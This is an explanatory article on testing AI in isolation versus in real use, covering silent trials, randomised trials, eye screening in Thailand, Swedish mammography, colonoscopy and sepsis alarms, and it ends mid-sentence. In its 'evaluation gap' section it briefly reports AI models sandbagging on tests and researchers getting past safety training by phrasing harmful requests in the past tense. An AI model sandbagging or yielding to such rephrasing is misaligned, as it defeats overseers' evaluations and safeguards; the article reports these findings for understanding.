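# Testing AI in isolation and testing it in real use with people

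## What the two kinds of test are and what each measures

Developers, hospitals, courts and governments test artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broadly different ways. In an in silico test, they run the software on a computer against material such as old X-rays, exam questions or a simulated road, and score the output. No real person uses that output or lives with its consequences. In a field evaluation, they put the system where people will use it, and measure what those people do with it and what happens afterwards. In silico tests are quick and cheap, and a developer can repeat them for every new version. Field evaluations can take months or years, cost far more, and may expose people to a system that turns out to be bad.

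Testing in isolation examines an algorithm, while testing in real use examines a system that includes the algorithm. An algorithm is a rule that turns an input into an output, such as a scan into a probability of disease or a question into a paragraph. The system also includes the data feed that supplies the algorithm, the screen that shows its output, the people who read that output, their workplace, and the people affected by the resulting decision. Two hospitals can install the same algorithm and end up with different systems because a nurse answers every alert in one, while alerts pile up in an inbox in the other.

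"In silico" is mock Latin for "in silicon", after the material of computer chips. It imitates "in vivo" (in a living organism) and "in vitro" (in glass, meaning outside the organism). The earliest known use is from 1987, when Christopher Langton announced a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists first applied the phrase only to simulations of natural or laboratory processes. Some medical AI researchers still use it in nearly that sense. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for computer models of a clinic's workflow, and calls trials that need a working installation "ex silico". The phrase now commonly has a wider sense, covering any test that runs entirely on a computer.

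### The steps from stored data to a released product

Several tests fall between the two extremes, and each includes some real-world condition that a simpler test leaves out. The order of these tests is most settled in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, lists six stages: stored data, external validation, a silent trial, an early clinical study, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. Simulations and scenario studies fit among these stages.

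Testing on stored data usually means holding back part of a dataset, training the algorithm on the rest and scoring it on the part held back. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, lets developers compare many models this way. The score shows whether what the algorithm learned carries over to new cases from the same source, but only if the split is clean. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, point out that if images of one patient are in both parts, the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease.

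External validation tests a model on data from places or times not used to build it. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Aziz and colleagues describe a model that detects chronic kidney disease from heart tracings, whose AUC fell from 0.885 on the developers' own patients to 0.861 at a community hospital. The AUC of a model for coronary artery disease fell from 0.89 to 0.83. Drops of this size are common, and the external score is a better guide to what a new hospital should expect.

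A simulation puts an artificial workplace around the algorithm. In the models that Dorosan and colleagues describe, simulated patients arrive, queue, and take up nurses' time and beds. This accounts for practical limits that accuracy scores leave out. An algorithm may correctly identify at-risk patients whom nobody has time to treat, and a more sensitive alarm threshold may lead to more confirmatory tests than the clinic can handle. Planners can try many thresholds in a simulation without involving real patients, but the simulated staff behave as the modeller assumed they would. The same caution applies to simulated users, which are language models that stand in for people when testing another AI system.

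In a silent trial, the algorithm runs on current cases as they arrive, and researchers record its outputs but don't show them to anyone who could act on them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The algorithm used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images held back for testing, but 0.50 on 523 new kidney scans from August to December 2020. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney in the new scans as obstructed.

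The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was obstructed. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image file format. The training images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version of the algorithm reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 scans. These AUCs overstate the recovery, though. At its working threshold, the original algorithm had correctly cleared 69% of unobstructed kidneys in the stored data, while the retrained one cleared 54% in the second silent trial.

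Further work on the stored images could not have exposed the format problem, because they all had the same format. A silent trial leaves out any human response. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for reading tissue samples, lists accuracy on incoming cases, delays and data compatibility among the things such a trial can assess, and pathologists' workload and reporting time among those it cannot directly establish. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review, led by the university's researchers, that found large differences in how teams run silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines for them.

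A scenario study tests real people on invented cases. Participants might read a description of an illness, consult a chatbot and say what they would do next. Unlike a test of the AI alone, this shows how people use a chatbot to reach a decision, including what they think to ask and whether they understand and believe the answer. It leaves out fear, fatigue, interruptions and any real consequences of being wrong.

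In a live pilot, a small group uses the system for real work. Pilots are good for finding practical problems, such as logins that fail and staff who override every suggestion or accept them all without checking (automation bias). They are usually too small to measure outcomes for people, and many have no comparison group.

A randomised trial compares groups of people, or whole clinics, assigned by chance to have the system or go without it. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the system. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 such trials and found that 70 of them (81%) reported positive primary results. That figure is encouraging but probably too high, because trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published. A positive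 result can also be on a process measure, meaning how staff did the work, rather than an outcome measure such as recovery or death.

Monitoring after release covers a longer period and more cases, so it can detect rare harms and drift, which is a change in performance as the data, or the relation between the data and the outcome, changes. But *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that helps can look as if it is getting worse. In an invented example, an alarm flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff respond and prevent 30 of those deteriorations. The records then show 20 deteriorations among 100 alarms, so the alarm's apparent hit rate drops from 50% to 20% because 30 patients were helped. Someone who watched only the accuracy figures might switch the system off.

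### Bench studies and situated studies

Researchers on decision support, meaning computer tools that help professionals make decisions, call the two ends of this range bench studies and situated studies. As Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) define them in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a bench study scores the machine's output in an idealised setting, while a situated study evaluates the person and the machine together under conditions that resemble the eventual workplace. They sorted 405 papers on clinical decision support and found 164 that evaluated a particular algorithm. Of these, 70 were situated, and only 31 of the 70 were prospective, meaning that they used newly collected cases. The search was not systematic, and they looked specifically for situated and prospective studies after a first pass found mostly bench studies on old data, so the true share of such studies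 is likely to be lower.

Wilson and colleagues warn that they divide the tests into two kinds for convenience. Studies can be situated to different degrees, from including a few realistic details to taking place fully within a working clinic. As a rule of thumb, they treat any concession to real conditions as making a study less of a bench test, provided that the study also evaluates the person and machine together.

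Under that proviso, a silent trial is still a bench test even though it runs inside a working hospital on that day's patients, because nobody responds to the output. A scenario study in a university office can count as partly situated if the conditions are realistic enough. Where a test takes place is therefore a poor guide to what it measured. It's more useful to ask whose behaviour the researchers observed and how closely the conditions matched real use.

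### Accuracy and effect

Most in silico tests report some form of accuracy. Let *f* be the algorithm, *X* an input drawn from a given set of cases, and *Y* the correct answer for that input. Then

accuracy = P( *f*(*X*) = *Y* ),

the probability that the output is right on that set. The last three words matter. An accuracy figure belongs to an algorithm and a set of cases jointly, and it can change when the cases change even if the algorithm does not.

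Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, give an example from cardiology. Algorithms can look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a common and inexpensive recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan, can confirm the diagnosis, so researchers know the right answer only for patients whose doctors ordered one. The rate of disease differs between those patients and everyone who has an ECG, so the share of positive results that are correct will differ too. The algorithm would find the missed cases in the wider group.

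Field evaluations that aim to show whether a system helps have to estimate something else. Let *O* be an outcome that matters, such as survival, time spent or a correct final decision. Then

effect = E[ *O* with the system ] − E[ *O* without it ],

where E stands for the average over the people or cases concerned. No one can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without the system. Researchers have to estimate one of the two averages from a comparable group, which is why trials randomise. Where randomisation is impossible, they fall back on weaker designs, such as comparing wards that receive the system at different dates. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should treat medical AI as an intervention on the patient and work backwards from the outcome they want to improve. "Without it" also needs care. The fair comparison is with whatever people would otherwise do,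 including searching the web or asking a colleague, and seldom with doing nothing.

The accuracy formula has no person in it, and the effect formula does not mention whether the algorithm was right. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Take 1,000 cases, each with a right and a wrong answer. People working alone get 700 right. The algorithm alone gets 900 right, and the two overlap like this:

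| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| People wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The algorithm can change the result only where it disagrees with the people using it. It could correct 240 of their errors and spoil 40 of their correct answers. Suppose people see the output in 80% of cases, because in the rest the data arrive late or nobody opens the screen. They would see 192 of the 240 useful corrections and 32 of the 40 harmful ones. If they adopt the algorithm's answer in half of these disagreements, they gain 96 correct answers and lose 16. The assisted total is 700 + 96 − 16 = 780.

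The algorithm is thus 90% accurate, and the effect of the system is 8 percentage points, from 70% to 78%. An in silico test would measure the 90% but not the 78%. The shortfall comes from how often people see the output and how often they accept it, and a run on stored data contains neither quantity.

The result also depends on which outputs people accept. If they switched to the algorithm's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, they would correct 144 errors and introduce 8, for a total of 836 correct cases. If they saw every output and could always tell good advice from bad, they would reach 940, so people using an algorithm can be more accurate than the algorithm alone.

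The example leaves out some complications of real cases. People may look less carefully once they expect help, which would bring their own number below 700. The algorithm may do worse on live cases than on stored ones. Even a correct decision may not improve the outcome, because the treatment may not work or may come too late.

### How to read a trial that finds no difference

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial of this invented system with 200 cases in each group, and the results happen to match the true rates exactly. There are 140 right answers without the system (70%) and 156 with it (78%), a difference of 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about −0.6 to +16.6 points.

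The interval contains zero, so by the usual convention the researchers report "no significant difference". A newspaper may then wrongly report that the system does not work. The example assumes that the system does work, and the trial's estimate of its effect was exactly right, but the trial had too few cases to distinguish an 8-point difference from no difference. With 1,000 cases in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 4 to 12 points, and the result would count as significant.

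The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A reader learns more from the ends of the interval than from whether the result is significant. The result of the trial with 200 cases per group is compatible with anything from a trivial harm to a gain of 16 points, so we learn little from it. If a larger trial gave an interval from −1 to +1 point, that would be evidence that the system makes hardly any difference, but both results would be called "not significant". It helps to decide beforehand what size of effect would be worth having, and then check whether the interval excludes it.

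The size of the gain also matters when a result is statistically significant. A confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9 points excludes zero, but the gain may still be too small to justify the price of the software.

### The evaluation gap

Most in silico tests of general-purpose models such as chatbots are benchmarks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's scores before release do not reliably predict how useful or how dangerous it will be in practice. According to the report, test results often seem to overstate usefulness because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks.

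They trace the gap to three limits of current testing. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, and some models do worse in tests than elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging. Second, some tests measure their target well but still do not predict behaviour in use. Third, nobody can foresee every way a model will fail. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

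Bengio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that benchmarks can fail to predict behaviour. In one, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only after release. I think the example is at least as much a reason to question the choice of benchmark, since a test aimed at false beliefs could catch this fault before release. The other study followed more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. This shows a hazard, but we can't conclude that there was a net harm without knowing how often the models gave such answers and how that compares with what people would have learned elsewhere.

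*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects cases from education, healthcare, software and law (28 according to the abstract, 25 according to a later section) and sorts what went wrong into three kinds of failure.

One of these mistakes is called proxy displacement, in which a convenient number replaces the thing that matters. In one healthcare case, an algorithm used the cost of patients' care to stand in for their need. Temporal collapse is the mistake of treating performance on the day as lasting ability. For example, students may finish more exercises with a chatbot but remember no more a month later. Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides a group for whom the system fails, as when a medical model works well overall but badly at one hospital.

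The cases were chosen to illustrate these failures, so the collection cannot show how common they are. The categories are still useful, partly because they also apply to field evaluations. A trial can have a poor outcome measure, end too early or report only an average.

As a remedy, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, which they define as a person's capability after using the system minus their capability before. They let "before" mean either the person's earlier level or the level the person would reach unaided at the same moment. Only the unaided level gives the effect as defined above, because a comparison with the earlier level also includes the effects of other changes over that time, such as practice at the job.

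They answer several objections, including that better benchmarks would close the gap. They agree that harder questions help, but argue that cost still wouldn't measure need and that a test taken once cannot track learning or its loss. Another objection is that long studies of real users are too slow and expensive. They respond that the time and money should be weighed against the harm such studies prevent. That is reasonable for a hospital alarm, but less so for a tool whose mistakes are easy to undo, and they accept that benchmarks are valuable for low-stakes tracking and rapid development.

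They conclude that, wherever the consequences are more than trivial, benchmark performance is necessary but not sufficient evidence of usefulness. "Necessary" is too strong if it means that a useful tool must score well by itself. In the 1,000 invented cases, a different algorithm could be right on only 600, fewer than the 700 people get right alone, and still correct 240 of their errors. It would then contradict 340 of their correct answers. If people see 80% of its outputs and accept 75% of the good corrections they see and 25% of the bad ones, they gain 144 cases and lose 68, which raises their total from 700 to 776. That is almost as many as people got right with the 90% algorithm when they accepted its corrections indiscriminately.

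## Reading medical images: eye screening in Thailand and mammography in Sweden

Hospitals keep large archives of images with known diagnoses, so developers can score image-reading software on them cheaply. Two systems that scored well on such archives later went into public screening programmes. Google's software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara checks mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer.

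### The eye system on stored photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment greatly lowers the risk, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for blocked or leaking vessels.

Two figures describe how well a screening test does this. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Developers can raise one and lower the other by moving the threshold at which the software flags disease. In 2016 Google's researchers tested the system on 9,963 stored photographs from the United States. At one threshold it had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% for disease that needed a specialist, and at a lower threshold it had 97.5% and 93.4%. *Performance of a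 Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists these results beside those of later tests. The system also did well in a later test on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, with 96.9% sensitivity and 95.6% specificity for moderate or worse retinopathy.

The system had therefore passed an external validation in the country where Google planned to try it, but the researchers had scored it only on photographs clear enough to grade.

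### Eleven Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this process. Nurses usually emailed several weeks' normal-looking photographs together, and the specialist replied in one or two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and typically waited days for an answer. Most nurses could tell that an eye looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

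Beede's team visited 11 clinics over eight months, interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as ungradable. Its designers built in this check because a guess based on a bad photograph could miss disease.

Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable photo had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photo showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. After seeing these problems, the researchers changed the rules. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began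 to review ungradable photos with the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed the trip had to make it.

The internet connection caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload each photograph for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Even so, some nurses welcomed the system. They hoped to learn from its grades and to use them as support when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

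These observations are good evidence that the problems occurred, and no test on gradable photographs could have revealed them. But the fieldwork had no comparison group and did not measure changes in patients' eyesight, so it can't show whether patients were worse off than under the old arrangement, in which everyone waited days or weeks for a result.

### The same system after 2020

Google's researchers also measured accuracy in Thai clinics in roughly the same period. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the correct answers. For disease that threatened sight, the system's sensitivity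 was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both.

The system was therefore at least as accurate as the specialists. The problems Beede's team had found in the same national programme were with the photographs, the connection and the referral rules, not the system's accuracy. The study was not a randomised trial. Every patient had the AI, so the study supports a claim about accuracy in live use but provides little evidence about the effect on health. Yuan and Lee (2022) made this criticism in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published alongside the study. They described the supposed advantages, such as patients being more likely to act on an immediate result, as "implied but unproven", and noted that patients referred sooner might still find no specialist to treat them.

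The largest check since then comes from India, where the system had screened more than 600,000 people by the time Brant and colleagues reported on it in 2025. They took a random sample of images made at 45 sites between 2019 and mid-2023, and had three American ophthalmologists grade each one. The main results from the four tests are close:

| Test | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
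| Stored US photographs, lower threshold | Needing a specialist | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Stored Thai photographs | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Live screening in Thailand | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use in India | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The disease definitions and the graders differ between rows, so small differences between them mean little. The Indian figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which would tend to remove the hardest cases. Many of the researchers also worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

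Poor photographs remained a problem. The system rejected 947 of the 4,537 images in the Indian sample as ungradable (20.9%), close to the share in Thailand years earlier. It rejected more images than it graded as moderate or worse retinopathy (674). Human specialists could not read 596 of the images (13.1%), so they could read at least 351 of those the system rejected. The other rejections were due to the photographs or the eyes themselves. The system rejected about a third of the images from patients over 60, whose lenses are more often cloudy, but only 15% of those from younger patients.

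Google set a high standard for image quality so that the software would grade only good pictures. A lower standard would reduce the rejection rate but also the accuracy. The clinics referred anyone with an ungradable image or a grade of moderate or worse, so a patient with severe disease could get the wrong grade and still reach a specialist. This helps to explain the "clinically important miss rate" of 0% for severe disease in the Indian report. The referral rule is a sensible safety measure, but it also led to visits by people who turned out to be healthy.

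Other screening systems have also had problems with ungradable photographs. In an American study reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those from specialist clinics. Some pictures showed eyelids and a few showed curtains, even though all the camera operators had been trained.

Newer trials have begun to test the advantage that Yuan and Lee called unproven. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, run by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and a Tanzanian hospital. Among those who needed a referral for retinopathy, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group with standard screening. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular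 diseases*, a review, describes a similar trial in Rwanda, where attendance was 51.5% when patients heard the AI's result at once and 39.6% when they waited for a human grader. The gain in both trials probably came more from faster results than from better reading of the images. Attending a clinic is also only a step towards saving sight, and neither result measures whether sight was saved.

### How the Swedish mammography trial worked

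Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may notice what the other misses. Radiologists are scarce and most mammograms are normal, so health services want software that could safely replace some second readings.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested Transpara, software that scores each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest), on stored mammograms from Norway. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It gave the same score to 45.0% of "interval cancers", which screening did not detect and which came to light before the next round. These results suggest that software could help radiologists catch some cancers they now miss. They can't show how many, because a radiologist still has to look at the marked spot and decide to call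 the woman back.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used the same version of the software at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

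MASAI both reduced the number of readers and gave the remaining readers a new aid, so it can show whether the combination works but not how much each change contributes.

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The danger was that a single reader would miss cancers. Healthcare in Europe reports that the researchers set a safety minimum of three detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about five in the existing programme. They checked the detection rate after the first 80,033 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

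*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) later reported the detection results for all the women. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, and those without it found 262, or 5.0 per 1,000. The number of readings was 44% lower with AI. The design limited this reduction to about 50%, since a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Why more detected cancers may not mean more benefit

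A screening programme can find more cancers without making anyone live longer. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery, drugs and worry with no benefit. In other cases, treatment does not change the course of the cancer, so an earlier diagnosis only means that the woman knows about it for longer.

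For this reason, the primary outcome of MASAI was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. That rate should fall if the extra detections include dangerous tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers.

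The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper end had to stay below 1.20, and it narrowly did. This supports the claim that the AI-supported method is not much worse than double reading on this measure, while needing far fewer readings. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

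MASAI also allows a rare comparison between a forecast from stored images and a trial in the same region. Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran the software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who went on to have interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). They judged 19.3% of the cancers potentially avoidable, counting only those that scored 10, that the software had marked in the right place, and that showed at least a faint sign to radiologists looking back. The trial's estimate was a 12% fall in interval cancers, with a confidence interval that easily includes 19% but excludes the 45% fall a reader might have expected from the raw share of interval cancers that scored 10 in Norway. The Swedish forecast was closer because it allowed for what a radiologist could see and act on.

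Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. The rise in sensitivity mostly repeats the detection result rather than providing separate evidence of benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI this gives 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Finding an overdiagnosed cancer at screening also raises sensitivity under this formula.

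Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which also had about 11 fewer interval cancers. That leaves about 65 extra cancers. Some may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and others may be overdiagnosed. Two years of follow-up can't separate the two, but later screening rounds could help. If the software mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening.

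*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this to suggest real benefit. An invasive tumour is more likely to become dangerous than one still confined to the milk ducts. But overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours that have not spread, so this evidence is only suggestive. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48), but these numbers are small and the researchers reported them only descriptively.

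The evidence for mammography itself is stronger. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, reported that women offered screening in a Swedish trial had fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths from breast cancer than women who were not. A trial comparing AI with double reading would need far more women or many more years to detect a difference in deaths, because both groups receive good screening.

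By the time a trial ends, the software has usually changed. In the Norwegian study of stored images, a newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did not improve on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). The new version was better at spotting cancers that radiologists had already found, which is less useful if the aim is to catch the ones they miss.

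### Older computer-aided mammography

Earlier software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), had raised similar hopes. It marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist looked at the marks after reading the image unaided. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998.

The early evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography came largely from old images. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) studied 115 cancers that had been visible on an earlier mammogram and that most of a panel of radiologists thought worth following up. The software marked 89 of them (77%), and they concluded that it could cut the number of missed cancers by that proportion. This assumed that radiologists would act on the correct marks, even though the software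 also marked a great many harmless spots. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined the records of 222,135 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. The rate of detected cancers rose only slightly, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

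*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without. The study addressed two possible objections to the earlier findings, that radiologists needed time to learn how to use the marks and that the software would work better with digital images than with film. Neither study was randomised, so differences between facilities may have affected the results. But 107 radiologists in the 2015 study had worked both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was lower when they used it.

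The older CAD software only added marks to a reading that a radiologist would have done anyway, and most of the marks were false, so radiologists could easily learn to ignore them. In MASAI, Transpara's score also determined how many people would read each mammogram, which saved work even where the marks made no difference. The newer software is also more accurate. For a health service, the most important difference is that Sweden can consult a large randomised trial before deciding on wider use, whereas American clinics had bought CAD for years before anyone knew whether it helped.

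### Colonoscopy and the question of lost skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called polyps. AI software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Developers can test it on recorded video, but the software can only flag polyps that the doctor brings into view, not those hidden behind a fold. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, ranks the evidence of benefit from AI as strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening, because both have randomised trials.

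Most of these trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients. The rate was 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without. Doctors found an average of 0.16 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy both with and without AI. Advanced adenomas are larger or look more abnormal under the microscope, and they carry a higher risk of cancer. Doctors using AI also removed more polyps that had no potential to become cancer.

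*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues, 2023) reports a Spanish trial that directly measured detection of advanced disease. The trial randomised 3,213 people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Doctors found advanced growths or cancer in 34.8% of the AI group and 34.6% of the control group, though they found more small polyps with AI.

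The detection rate became a standard measure because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the following years. But that link comes from comparing doctors, and those who find more adenomas may also clean the bowel more thoroughly and look behind more folds. So software that raises the rate by pointing out tiny polyps may not give patients the same protection. Removing small adenomas may still prevent some cancers, but showing this would take many years of follow-up.

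Doctors who get used to the boxes may also become worse at finding polyps without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

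The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients before and after may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments did not capture. The centres also became busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was only about 25%, below the rate before AI arrived. If the software helps as much as the randomised trials suggest, this points to a change in patients or working conditions that lowered detection both with and without AI. But the doctors' own searching may instead have weakened so much that the software no longer made up for it. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, though it is long enough for them to get used to waiting for the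 software to mark what it finds.

A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it. If the loss is real, it also affects the trials that found a benefit. When the same doctors examine both groups of patients and already rely on AI, the control group no longer represents care before the software arrived, so the trial will overstate what the software adds.

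## Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when given early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, are also common in patients with other conditions, and no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis.

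Many hospitals run software that checks medical records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. A sepsis alarm scores every patient repeatedly, sometimes for weeks, whereas mammography software scores each examination once. Repeated scoring makes it harder to decide what counts as a correct prediction, and different choices lead to very different results.

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic medical record software, released its first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk:

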